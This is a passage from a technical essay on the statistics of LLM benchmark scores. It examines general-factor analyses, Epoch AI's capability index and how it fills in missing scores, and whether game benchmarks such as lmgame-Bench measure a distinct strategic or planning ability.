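| Holm and colleagues | 83 | 8 | Parallel analysis | 1 | 75% (first component) |
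| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Eigenvalue rule and parallel analysis | 1 | 90% (first component) |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 | 72%, or 41% after a logit |

The largest shares in this table run from 33 to 90 per cent, but some of the gap disappears when one puts the same question to each set of scores. The size of the first principal component depends mostly on the average correlation, as the four-task example showed. With *p* tasks and an average correlation of *r̄*, its share of the variance is at least

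$$\frac{1+(p-1)\bar r}{p}$$

This gives 58 per cent for Burnell and colleagues, who had 27 tasks with an average correlation of 0.56, and 75 per cent for Ilić and Gignac, who had 12 tasks with an average of 0.73. The data from Burnell and colleagues therefore had a strong general dimension too, even though they reported three factors. It doesn't appear in the published percentages because the rotation divided it among the three factors, as varimax did in the four-task example.

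The rule for deciding how many factors to keep explains more of the gap. Parallel analysis supported one factor in Ilić and Gignac's data, but they kept two because they also checked how well one factor reproduced the correlations. The result also depends on the number of models. Holm and colleagues repeated their analysis on four other leaderboards, and parallel analysis supported two factors in each. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, with 2,859 models and six tasks, the second factor passed although it explained only 3 per cent of the common variance. In the Danish table, with only 83 models, a second factor that explained 7 per cent failed. A study that finds one factor may therefore have had too few models to detect a second.

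The choice of tasks explains the rest of the difference between studies. HELM had four next-word prediction tasks, which correlated with the arithmetic word problems at only 0.15 to 0.37 in the sample of 29 models, and these four tasks produced the language-modelling factor. Further training to follow instructions separated them from the other tasks, as it correlated at −0.50 with the language-modelling factor and at +0.44 with the reasoning factor. The later studies don't test next-word prediction, so they could not have found this factor. Holm and colleagues also analysed HELM Lite, a smaller successor without those tasks, and still found two factors, which accounted for 78 and 19 per cent of the common variance.

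### How much of the general factor is size

A large model usually beats a small one at most things, so a general factor may only separate large models from small ones. This is Kearns's main objection to factor models of benchmark scores. The method was made for people, who have no equivalent of a parameter count, so it doesn't account for model size. According to the thesis, the resulting factors are often stand-ins for size.

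In three of the studies, ability can be compared with model size. In Burnell and colleagues, the logarithm of model size correlated at 0.70 with comprehension, 0.51 with reasoning and 0.49 with language modelling. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of parameters and the general factor, or 0.62 when they used ranks. Ability rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. Among the 38 Danish-tested models with a known size, the overall score correlated with size at about 0.6.

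Squaring these correlations suggests that size accounts for between a quarter and a half of the differences, which leaves much of the general factor unexplained. Two of Ilić and Gignac's tests with the average general loading of 0.81 would correlate at 0.66 through the general factor alone. If size affects them only through that factor, with which it correlates at 0.54, they would still correlate at 0.57 among models of equal size. These figures may understate the influence of scale, because the number of parameters is an imperfect measure of it and doesn't capture differences in training data and computation.

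Kearns's alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, adds model size to the ordinary factor model, which already includes measurement error. Kearns's model assumes that a language model's size influences its capabilities, and that its scores reflect those capabilities plus measurement error. Observational scaling laws, which predict performance from principal components, take their form from research on size but have no error term. Kearns argues that they therefore fit the quirks of particular benchmarks.

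Kearns fitted all three to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard on tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning questions. The structured model did better than the factor model on fit indices that reward simplicity, and its solution had no dominant factor. It also predicted scores on other benchmarks more accurately than the observational scaling laws did, which is the stronger argument for the model because those scores were not used to fit it. The absence of a dominant factor is less surprising, because the structured model includes size as a separate term, which removes much of what large models have in common from the factors.

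Whether to control for scale depends on the purpose. To test whether strategic skill is more than a by-product of scale, it makes sense to compare models of similar size. To predict how a particular model will bargain, there is no reason to remove scale, because it is useful information. In practice, researchers often can't control for size because developers keep the sizes of many leading models secret. Krakauer could find parameter counts for only 13 of 39 models.

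### Does general ability suppress the rest?

In April 2026, Krakauer concluded that AI models show "general intelligence suppressing specialized intelligences". If that were right, a strategic skill might exist, but models with more of it might have less ordinary ability. The claim rests mainly on the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks: MMLU, school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), coding (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond).

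Krakauer subtracted the first principal component from these scores and correlated the residuals. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. School arithmetic and graduate science, for instance, correlated at −0.80. Krakauer interprets the negative correlations as a trade-off in which a model that gains on one kind of task loses on another.

The arithmetic of the method produces the negative average by itself. If the first component weights all *p* benchmarks equally, the leftovers add up to zero for every model, so a model with a positive leftover on one benchmark must have negative leftovers elsewhere. A sum that is always zero has no variance. With leftovers of equal variance, this requires

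$$p+p(p-1)\bar r=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \bar r=-\frac{1}{p-1}$$

For five benchmarks the average has to be −0.25. Krakauer's weights are almost equal, from 0.44 to 0.46, and the average was −0.24. Any five benchmarks with such similar weights would have given about the same result.

The four-task example from the previous section shows how misleading the individual correlations can be. It contains a general factor, an exam factor and a strategic factor, with no trade-offs. But subtracting its first component leaves a correlation of −0.6 between each exam task and each strategic task, and only 0.2 between two tasks of the same type. Subtracting the general factor of a bifactor model would have left zero correlation between tasks of different types and a positive correlation between tasks of the same type.

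Another of Krakauer's analyses counts against a trade-off. Release date alone explains 47 to 72 per cent of the variance in each of the five benchmarks. After Krakauer removed that trend, all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component still explained 77 per cent of the variance. A model that was better than others of its age on one benchmark tended to be better on the rest.

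The relative sizes of the leftover correlations give some information. Competition mathematics correlates with graduate science (+0.59), and school arithmetic correlates with coding (+0.53). The second component, which separates these two pairs, accounts for about two thirds of the variance that the first one leaves. But the first component leaves only a tenth of the total variance, the sample is 19 models, and parallel analysis kept only one component.

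Krakauer also argues that the general factor weakened. The first component explained 92 per cent of the variance in seven models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77 per cent in seven models from the following six months, but samples of seven are too small to establish a difference of this size. For the four newest models, from September 2024 on, Krakauer uses four benchmarks and reports that the first component explains 64 per cent of the variance and the second has an eigenvalue of 1.88, which Krakauer treats as a hint of a second factor. These two figures are inconsistent, because the eigenvalues of a correlation matrix of four benchmarks add up to 4, and 64 per cent of 4 is 2.56, which together with 1.88 makes 4.44. The probable cause is a mismatch between dividing by *n* and by *n* − 1, which inflates eigenvalues by a third when there are four models. Correcting for this gives a second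 eigenvalue of about 1.41, which is unremarkable because four models can produce at most three eigenvalues above zero, and these must average at least 1.33. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

The paper calls the rotation of the general factor its most consequential result. When DeepSeek V3 entered the sample, the weights of the first component turned by 6.4 degrees. The cosine of that angle is 0.994, so the old and new directions are almost identical. Dropping DeepSeek V3 from the full sample turned the weights by 5.6 degrees, which suggests that this one unusual model caused most of the movement.

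### Strategic tasks in these test sets

None of the six analyses in the table contained a strategic task as defined here:

- HELM's 27 tasks cover question answering, summarising, classification, reasoning puzzles and next-word prediction.
- Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests are exam questions, arithmetic problems and sentence completions.
- The eight Danish tasks test knowledge, reading and writing.
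- Artificial Analysis's ten benchmarks are standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and practical work.
- BIG-Bench Hard consists of separate reasoning questions.
- Krakauer's five benchmarks are exams and short coding problems.

Some general-purpose benchmarks come close to testing planning. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* cites Terminal-Bench, for example, whose command-line tasks take many steps but involve no opponent or negotiation.

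The same paper also introduces NeuroCognition, a benchmark that adapts three psychological tests for language models. In Raven's matrices, the model works out the missing cell of a three-by-three pattern. In the spatial working memory test, it searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes it has already ruled out, which takes some forethought. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, it has to discover the rule for matching cards from feedback, and the rule changes without warning. Across ten models, the overall NeuroCognition score correlated at 0.86 with the average score on eleven standard benchmarks. That average is a reasonable proxy for the general factor, since all ten benchmarks in the factor analysis loaded heavily on that factor.

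The picture version of Raven's matrices was the exception, correlating at 0.09 with the general average but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, a set of abstract puzzles. The paper presents this as evidence of a separate ability for visual reasoning. The 0.87 correlation is based on six models, so its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. Even with all ten models, the interval for the 0.09 correlation would run from about −0.6 to 0.7. The two other tests correlated at only 0.43 and 0.24 with the outside benchmarks meant to measure the same skill, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

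Burnell and colleagues warn that finding abilities beyond their three may require new kinds of task. Adding one card game to any of these tables wouldn't be enough, because whatever the game had in common with bargaining or planning would be counted as task-specific variance, along with its measurement error. Next-word prediction got its own factor because HELM had four tests of it, and a strategic factor would likewise need several strategic tasks in the same table.

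## The Epoch Capabilities Index and what remains after the first component

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, maintains a much broader score table that includes several games. It combines the scores into the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number for each model's general ability. The first version, in 2025, combined 39 benchmarks. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* listed 59, and the index covered 264 models.

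Most of the cells in such a table are empty. To develop the method, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores fill about a fifth of the cells, with an average of about seven per model. Zhu could discard every incomplete row, but doing so here would probably leave no models.

### One scale for models that took different tests

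The method borrows from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that each model has one capability *C*, that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and that model *m* should get the following score on benchmark *b*:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, which have a slope of 0.21, a model must gain about 13 index points to go from 20 to 80 per cent. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, it must gain about 35.

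Solving the formula for *C* shows how the index can link models that have no test in common:

$$C_m=D_b+\frac{\text{logit}(\text{score})}{\alpha_b}$$

Suppose benchmarks A and B both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 73 per cent on A and 27 per cent on B. The logits are about +1 and −1, so the model's capability is 10 points above A's difficulty and 10 points below B's. B is therefore 20 points harder than A. If a second model took only A, a third took only B, and each scored 50 per cent, the third would be 20 points more capable than the second, although they never took the same test.

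Real scores don't fit a pattern this neatly, and the slopes are unknown too, so Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together. The estimation is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of a single best guess. A model's published index is the average of the range for its capability. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 per cent, because models of very different capability can all score close to 0 or 100.

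One number per model reproduces the scores fairly well. The formula explains 71 per cent of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 per cent for those with more than 40. But Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to these same scores. For a stricter test, they used results from outside the table, the time horizons that the evaluation organisation METR publishes. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60 per cent of the models and used it to predict the time horizons of the rest. Capability explained 85 per cent of the variation, against 75 per cent for the science exam GPQA Diamond and a median of 62 per cent across 18 single benchmarks. The index now includes METR's time horizons, so they can no longer serve as an outside check.

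Ho and colleagues' formula allows for only one ability, so any sign of a second has to come from the gaps between predicted and actual scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, in which models work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

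GeoBench resembles a popular guessing game, and four other entries on the list of 59 involve games or game puzzles: BALROG, Chess Puzzles, Mystery Game Puzzles and EBR-bench. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), EBR-bench tests whether a model learns from experience by having it repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. The July 2026 results gave little evidence that models learn this way.

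Epoch AI requires scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out benchmarks with Elo ratings, which estimate strength from contests and have no upper limit. The strengths that Shadarevian and colleagues estimated from card games, some of them negative, wouldn't fit either, but a win rate against a fixed opponent would.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity, but there is none for games. For software and mathematics, the method keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from the scores in that domain. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does better at mathematics than its other results suggest. Two benchmarks in a domain are enough, so a games index would be easy to build. But it would assume that games share an ability, so it couldn't test whether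 they do.

### The first two components

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked directly for further dimensions with a principal component analysis of the data behind the index. The analysis kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. For models with results at several reasoning settings, it used the best result. It applied a logit to the scores and filled each missing score with an average from the five most similar models.

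The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its twelve largest weights, which make up 80 per cent of the sum of squared weights, were all positive and ranged from 0.19 to 0.30. GPQA Diamond had the largest, followed by the coding test Aider Polyglot at 0.29 and a mock mathematics competition at 0.28. BALROG had a weight of 0.27, higher than SWE-bench Verified (0.23) and both parts of FrontierMath (0.25 and 0.19), a set of very hard mathematics problems.

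BALROG is a set of six single-player games. In the simplest, the model carries out instructions, such as picking up a named object, in a small grid world. In others, it finds its way through a text adventure, gathers materials and makes tools to survive, or pushes word blocks that change the rules. The hardest is NetHack, a dungeon game that can take people years to master. These games require exploration, memory and planning over many moves, but no bargaining and no opponent who tries to guess what the model will do. In the terms used here, BALROG consists mainly of planning tasks.

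If the analysis standardised the columns, the published figures limit the first eigenvalue and therefore BALROG's loading. No loading can exceed 1, so GPQA Diamond's weight of 0.30 implies an eigenvalue of at most about 11. The published weights for the first two components name 18 different benchmarks, so a first component that explains half the variance must have an eigenvalue of at least about 9. BALROG's loading would then be between 0.8 and 0.9, and the general component would account for between two thirds and four fifths of the variance in its game scores. Those scores would follow the component about as closely as most exam scores do.

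The second component was only borderline in the parallel analysis. Seven benchmarks make up more than 80 per cent of its squared weights:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight on second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operates a computer through its screen | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operates a computer through its screen | 0.35 |
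| Factorio Learning Environment | Builds factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solves research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicts simple physics from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answers questions about videos | −0.35 |

The essay first describes this pattern as good at agentic tasks, bad at vision and perhaps bad at mathematics. A colleague of its author summarized it as "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on the component are all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The bottom five are all from OpenAI and include both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so the component doesn't simply rank models by ability. Epoch AI takes the pattern as slight evidence that developers work on skills separately, rather than that one deep ability drives them all.

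Factorio's weight is therefore not evidence of strategic skill. Mining ore and building automated factories in the game takes long-term planning, but models play by writing programs that place and connect the machines. The benchmark groups with tests of office work and computer use, at which Claude models of that period were strong. BALROG isn't among the seven, so its weight on this component can be at most 0.26 in either direction. If the component reflected an ability to plan in games, BALROG should have had a large weight too.

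Factorio's 0.33 also means less than BALROG's 0.27, because the second component accounts for much less variance than the first. If the second component had an eigenvalue of 2, for example, Factorio's loading would be 0.47, and the component would account for 22 per cent of the variance in Factorio scores. The index no longer includes Factorio.

### How filling in missing scores shapes the result

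Epoch filled in missing scores with a nearest-neighbour method. If a model has no BALROG score, for example, the method finds the five models with BALROG scores whose other scores are most similar to this model's. It then fills the gap with the average of their BALROG scores, giving closer models more weight. In a table of twenty benchmarks, a model with only the minimum eight scores would have more filled-in scores than real ones.

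Suppose that half of all scores go missing at random in the earlier four-task example, which has a general factor and a group factor for each pair of tasks. Suppose also that we replace each missing score with the plain average of five other models' scores, using different models for each gap. The outcome depends on how well those five models match the model with the missing score.

| Table | Correlation within pairs | Correlation across pairs | First component | Contrast between exams and strategic tasks | Each remaining component |
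|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.80 | 0.60 | 75% | 15% | 5% |
| Half filled in, from models of equal general ability | 0.77 | 0.71 | 80% | 9% | 6% |
| Half filled in, from random models | 0.33 | 0.25 | 46% | 21% | 17% |

In the second row, the filled-in scores have the right general level but don't reflect any strategic skill specific to that model. If a model is unusually good at cards and has no negotiation score, the filled-in score comes from models that are probably ordinary at cards. Averaging five models also smooths out the quirks of each, so the general factor grows and the strategic cluster nearly vanishes. In the third row, the filled-in scores carry no information about the model, so every correlation falls. The contrast between exams and strategic tasks explains a larger share of the variance than before, but is hard to distinguish from the noise components next to it.

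Real neighbours lie somewhere between these cases. If Epoch's table had about twenty standardised columns, a first component that explains half the variance implies an average correlation below 0.5. Epoch AI elsewhere reports a higher figure, a median rank correlation of 0.73 between its better-covered benchmarks. Poorly matched neighbours could have weakened the correlations in the table, and so could the variety of its tasks, which included video questions and computer use.

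Filling in missing scores can also strengthen a pattern. The method picks neighbours by their scores on all shared benchmarks, so a Claude model's neighbours will often be other Claude models, and its filled-in scores will follow the Claude profile. This preserves a profile that shows up in many benchmarks, but not a skill that shows up only in two rarely used games. Rarely used benchmarks also have few models to average over. If only six models had played Factorio, every other model's Factorio score would be an average of five of those six.

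Parallel analysis doesn't remove the difficulty, because filling in missing scores itself creates correlations. It would be fairer to delete the same cells from the random tables and fill them in the same way. The second component is so close to the threshold that this could determine whether it passes.

### Four axes instead of one

A statistical model with several dimensions can also be fitted using only the scores that exist. Researchers outside Epoch published one in September 2026, mainly to put people and language models on the same scale. A single ability score can't reproduce both groups' results, because ordinary people solve most ARC-AGI puzzles but do little better than chance on GPQA's science questions, and many language models show the opposite pattern.

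The researchers gave every test-taker *m* four abilities θ and every benchmark *b* four loadings *a*, which state how much each ability counts. In outline, the expected score is

$$c_b+(1-c_b)\,\sigma\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4}a_{bk}\,\theta_{mk}-d_b\right)$$

where σ is the S-shaped curve of the Epoch index, *d* the difficulty and *c* the score from pure guessing. Because the abilities add up, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but its estimates did not settle.

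Only 6 per cent of the table's cells had a score, partly because each reasoning setting counted as a separate test-taker. The average test-taker had about six scores, very few for estimating four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the estimation each produced one of two different sets of axes.

They therefore added two assumptions. The first is a fixed ordering of people: a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every skill, and a committee is at least as good as any of its members. With this assumption alone, the runs still disagreed about the axes. The second is a tendency for each new model in a family, such as the Claude Opus line, to improve on the one before it, by more when the gap between releases is longer. The data can override it. With both assumptions, all ten runs agreed on four axes:

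| Axis | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry and biology questions, GPQA, FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, the older ARC science questions, BoolQ |

The ten runs still gave two different placements of the nine human groups. Four runs placed the groups, on average, 2.71 units lower on the agentic axis and 1.58 units higher on the legacy axis than the other six did. Both solutions fit the scores equally well. They also differed on 18 older or small models but not on the leading ones, so the difference affects comparisons with people far more than comparisons between current models.

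The researchers checked the predictions by estimating the probability that the model would give each score if it had not seen that score. They then summed the logarithms of these probabilities. The four-axis model's total was about 1,000 higher than a one-axis model's, with a standard error of 33. It was also 107 higher than the total for a four-axis model without the two assumptions, and 191 higher than for a three-axis model with them. Some of the large advantage over one axis may come from the human scores and the puzzles that people find easy, which a one-axis model handles badly. The advantage doesn't measure how many abilities separate one language model from another.

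Four axes are also compatible with a strong general factor. The researchers allowed only positive loadings, so the model can't contain a contrast like Epoch's second component, and general ability has no axis of its own. It can instead appear as correlated abilities on the four axes, much as a rotation divided it between two factors in the earlier example. The legacy axis partly reflects when people ran the tests. The newest models tested on the eight benchmarks that define it most clearly date from mid-2024 or earlier.

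None of the axes is strategic. GBAEval, one of the benchmarks that define the agentic axis, is named after the Game Boy Advance, but models don't play games in it. They write an emulator, a program that imitates the console, from scratch. *Introducing GBA Eval* (Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2026) explains that the console has no source of randomness, so the same button presses at the same moments always produce the same pictures. The graders feed recorded button presses into the model's emulator and a trusted one, then compare the two frame by frame. Epoch AI notes that these replays count most towards the score, with further tests of the hardware's behaviour and sound. A model can get full marks without choosing a move in a game. Yang and colleagues don't offer the result as a measure of general coding ability, since it comes from one long piece of software work.

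The other agentic benchmarks in the table also consist of long work tasks, so the axis is closer to persistence in software and office work than to strategy. This fits where Factorio fell in Epoch's analysis but does not show where games would fall. The researchers named each axis after benchmarks that draw on that skill and almost nothing else. A game such as NetHack, which takes knowledge, spatial reasoning and persistence, could load on three axes and define none of them. If games shared something beyond the four axes, the prediction errors would be correlated across games, which can only be tested with models that have played several games.

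## Games analysed together with exams, coding and mathematics

*lmgame-Bench* reports scores for 13 models on six video games and compares eight of those models on 20 benchmarks of knowledge, physics, mathematics, coding, vision, language and puzzles.

Four of the six games are planning tasks: Sokoban; Tetris, where the player fits falling shapes into rows; 2048, where the player merges numbered tiles on a small grid; and Candy Crush, where the player has a limited number of moves to line up matching sweets. In Ace Attorney, a courtroom story, the player looks for contradictions in testimony. Super Mario Bros depends heavily on well-timed jumps. None of the games involves negotiation or a rival who tries to outguess the model, so the results are mainly evidence about planning.

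### Rank correlations among eight models

The researchers turned each game and benchmark into a ranking of the eight models and compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on two tests and *n* is the number of models, then

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

With eight models, this is 1 − Σ*d*²/84. The table below ranks the models by their published scores with the harness. The best score gets an 8, and tied models each get the average of their ranks.

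| Model | Sokoban | Tetris | 2048 | Candy Crush | Ace Attorney | Super Mario Bros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7.5 | 8 |
| o1 | 4.5 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 7.5 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 5 |

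Tetris and 2048 put the models in nearly the same order. Only o1 and o3 change places, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 0.98. The average correlation across all ten pairs of games that exclude Super Mario Bros is 0.82. Super Mario Bros has an average correlation of 0.07 with the other five games. Its scores vary a lot from run to run, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis. The conference slides for *lmgame-Bench* give another reason for the odd results. A model sees one picture after each action and must choose how many frames a jump should last. It often misjudges the length even when it has correctly described the pipe it needs to clear.

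Sokoban correlated strongly with mathematics and coding benchmarks, and Candy Crush with coding benchmarks. Tetris and 2048 correlated most strongly with EnigmaEval, a set of long puzzles, and with NYT Connections, in which the player sorts words into hidden groups. Ace Attorney correlated strongly with a language test.

These pairings sound plausible, but eight models are too few to establish them. To get a confidence interval for a correlation *r*, one converts it to

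$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3), or 0.447 for eight models. An observed correlation of 0.7 has a *z* of 0.87. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives −0.01 and 1.74, and converting back gives a 95 per cent interval of about −0.01 to 0.94. The interval for a rank correlation is slightly wider still.

Five games and 20 benchmarks give 100 correlations. If every true correlation were 0.7, about nine would still come out above 0.9 and about eleven below 0.3 by chance. A list of each game's most correlated benchmarks would look informative even though the games did not differ in how they correlate with the benchmarks.

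### Four features

The researchers also looked for abilities behind the rankings with a *low-rank factorisation*. This starts from a table *X* with eight rows for the models and 25 columns for the 20 benchmarks and five games. It approximates *X* by the product of two smaller tables:

$$X\approx UV,\qquad x_{mb}\approx\sum_{k=1}^{4}u_{mk}\,v_{kb}$$

*U* holds each model's strength on four features, and *V* holds the weight of each feature in each benchmark. If a game has a weight of 0.6 on one feature, 0.4 on another and 0 on the other two, a model with strengths of 0.9 and 0.5 on those first two features should score 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

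Analysts commonly find the two tables by starting with arbitrary numbers in *V* and choosing the *U* that brings the product closest to *X*. They then hold *U* fixed, choose the best *V* in the same way, and repeat both steps until the error stops shrinking. A penalty on the weights can push small ones to zero, so each benchmark draws on only a few features. Analysts name each feature after the benchmarks with the largest weights on it.

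| Feature | Benchmarks with large weights | Games that draw on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Language and broad knowledge | MMLU-Pro, MultiChallenge | Ace Attorney |
| 2. Coding | BigCodeBench, Aider | Candy Crush |
| 3. Symbols and puzzles | EnigmaEval, NYT Connections | Sokoban, Tetris, 2048, Candy Crush |
| 4. Physical reasoning | PHYBench, EMMA | Sokoban |

The researchers conclude that games combine abilities that other benchmarks test separately. However, all four planning games in the table draw on feature 3, which might instead be a planning ability that puzzles also require.

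The factorisation doesn't show which of these readings is right, partly because it has no general factor. Calculated from the ranks printed in the paper, the average correlation between the 20 benchmarks is 0.70. By the formula given earlier, the first principal component then accounts for at least 71 per cent of the variance. A factorisation into four features of similar standing splits this common ranking among them, as varimax did in the four-task example. The researchers also point out that other factorisations would fit equally well and that features need not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

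The small number of models is a further problem. Once the column averages are subtracted, a table with eight rows has at most seven independent dimensions. The four largest account for at least four sevenths (57 per cent) of the variance, even if the scores are random. Four features will therefore seem to summarise almost any eight-row table quite well.

The features also shift when the data change slightly. After adding Super Mario Bros, the researchers described the third feature as puzzle solving and coding, although coding had previously been a separate feature. They also mapped the benchmarks, placing similar ones close together. In the map based on scores, Sokoban is close to EnigmaEval and a hard general exam. In the map based on ranks, it is apart from the others, and Candy Crush and 2048 are near two mathematics tests.

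A better way to choose the number of features is to hide some scores and see how many features predict them best. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) did this with a table of public benchmark scores and found that two features gave the smallest error. In the largest complete parts of the table, two dimensions explained more than 90 per cent of the variance. Two may still overstate the number of abilities, because one dimension can reflect only how hard each benchmark is if the analyst doesn't first subtract each benchmark's average score.

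### Predicting games from other benchmarks

In a third analysis, the researchers predicted each game's ranking from the models' ranks in five categories of benchmark. They fitted non-negative weights by least squares, since being worse at mathematics should not make a model better at a game. They then repeated the analysis with other categories. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings.

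| Game | Language, physics, vision, mathematics, coding | Knowledge, puzzles, vision, mathematics, coding | Knowledge, vision, mathematics, coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Candy Crush | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Ace Attorney | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Tetris | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Super Mario Bros | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 2048 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.36 |

The fit for 2048 rises from 0.25 to 0.73 when puzzles and knowledge replace language and physics, so the low fit in the first column is not enough to show that 2048 takes a skill the exams don't measure.

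The weights are just as unstable. The largest weight for Ace Attorney is on language (3.4) in the first column, which fits a game full of dialogue, but on puzzles (4.9) in the second and knowledge (4.5) in the third. Tetris depends mostly on coding and mathematics in the first column but almost entirely on puzzles in the second, where the weight on mathematics falls to 0.005. When the categories rank the models in nearly the same order, one category can replace another, and small differences determine which one gets the weight.

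Even the high correlations are weak evidence, because the researchers measured them on the same eight language models they used to set the weights. With ordinary least squares, five predictors unrelated to a game would on average explain five sevenths of the variance among eight models, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.85, the figure reported for Ace Attorney. Ruling out negative weights roughly halves the variance that unrelated predictors explain, but this still leaves a correlation of about 0.6. The researchers also tried a regression that included squares and products of three categories. It had ten weights for eight language models, so if negative weights had been allowed, it could have fitted any ranking perfectly.

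The fits for Tetris and 2048 are inconsistent with the published scores. With the harness, the model rankings on the two games correlate at 0.98. A prediction that correlates at 0.83 with the Tetris ranking must therefore correlate at 0.68 or more with the 2048 ranking, and a least-squares fit to 2048 would do at least as well, but the reported correlation is 0.25. The fits may have used other runs, perhaps those without the harness, or one of the numbers may be wrong. For Tetris and Ace Attorney, the first set of results also gives the same number for the correlation and the offset (a constant added to the prediction). One of the two is probably a copying error, though the other two columns suggest that the correlations are about right.

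Fans have posted the script of Ace Attorney online. Among 11 models, those that could reproduce more of the script also scored higher in the game (*r* = 0.77). The researchers then replaced the names, paraphrased the text and told the models to reason from the evidence. Among the six models they retested, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.62 and was no longer statistically significant, but with so few models the drop could be due to chance. Some of the game's link with language and knowledge could come from memory of the script.

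### Mixture or cluster

The ranks for the 20 benchmarks allow a direct test of whether the games form a cluster, but the 2025 text of *lmgame-Bench* appears to print them wrongly. Its caption gives 1 as the best rank, yet GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick has rank 1 on 18 of the 20 benchmarks, and these two models did worst in most of the games. The best rank is almost certainly 8.

Some problems remain after the scale is reversed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024 that answers without extended reasoning, would beat o1 on ten benchmarks and come first on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, ahead of o3. Sokoban would correlate with the four mathematics benchmarks at only 0.22 to 0.41, although the paper reports strong correlations with mathematics. Some column labels may also be wrong. Exchanging the columns for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o4-mini gives Sokoban a correlation of 0.87 with AIME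 2025 and 0.79 with the coding test Aider, which matches the paper's description much better. This exchange is only a guess, but it shows how much the correlations depend on the labels.

| Average rank correlation | Labels as printed | Two columns exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 20 benchmarks | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Among the five games | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Between games and benchmarks | 0.45 | 0.74 |
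| Between what the games share and what the benchmarks share | 0.60 | 0.97 |

The last row uses the calculation Spearman applied to Latin and French exams. If the column labels are correct as printed, the games form a clear cluster, and only about a third of what they share is also common to the benchmarks. If the two columns were swapped, the cluster disappears and the games look like five more tests of the same general ability. A swap is more plausible than the printed labels, so the evidence leans towards the general factor, but the doubt about the labels makes it too weak to settle the question.

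Correct labels would not make the sample much more informative. Five of the eight models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and the other three rank lowest in all five games. This split alone would produce an average correlation of 0.71 between any two games, even if the order within each group were random. The remaining variation is too little to show that Sokoban draws on physics or Candy Crush on coding.

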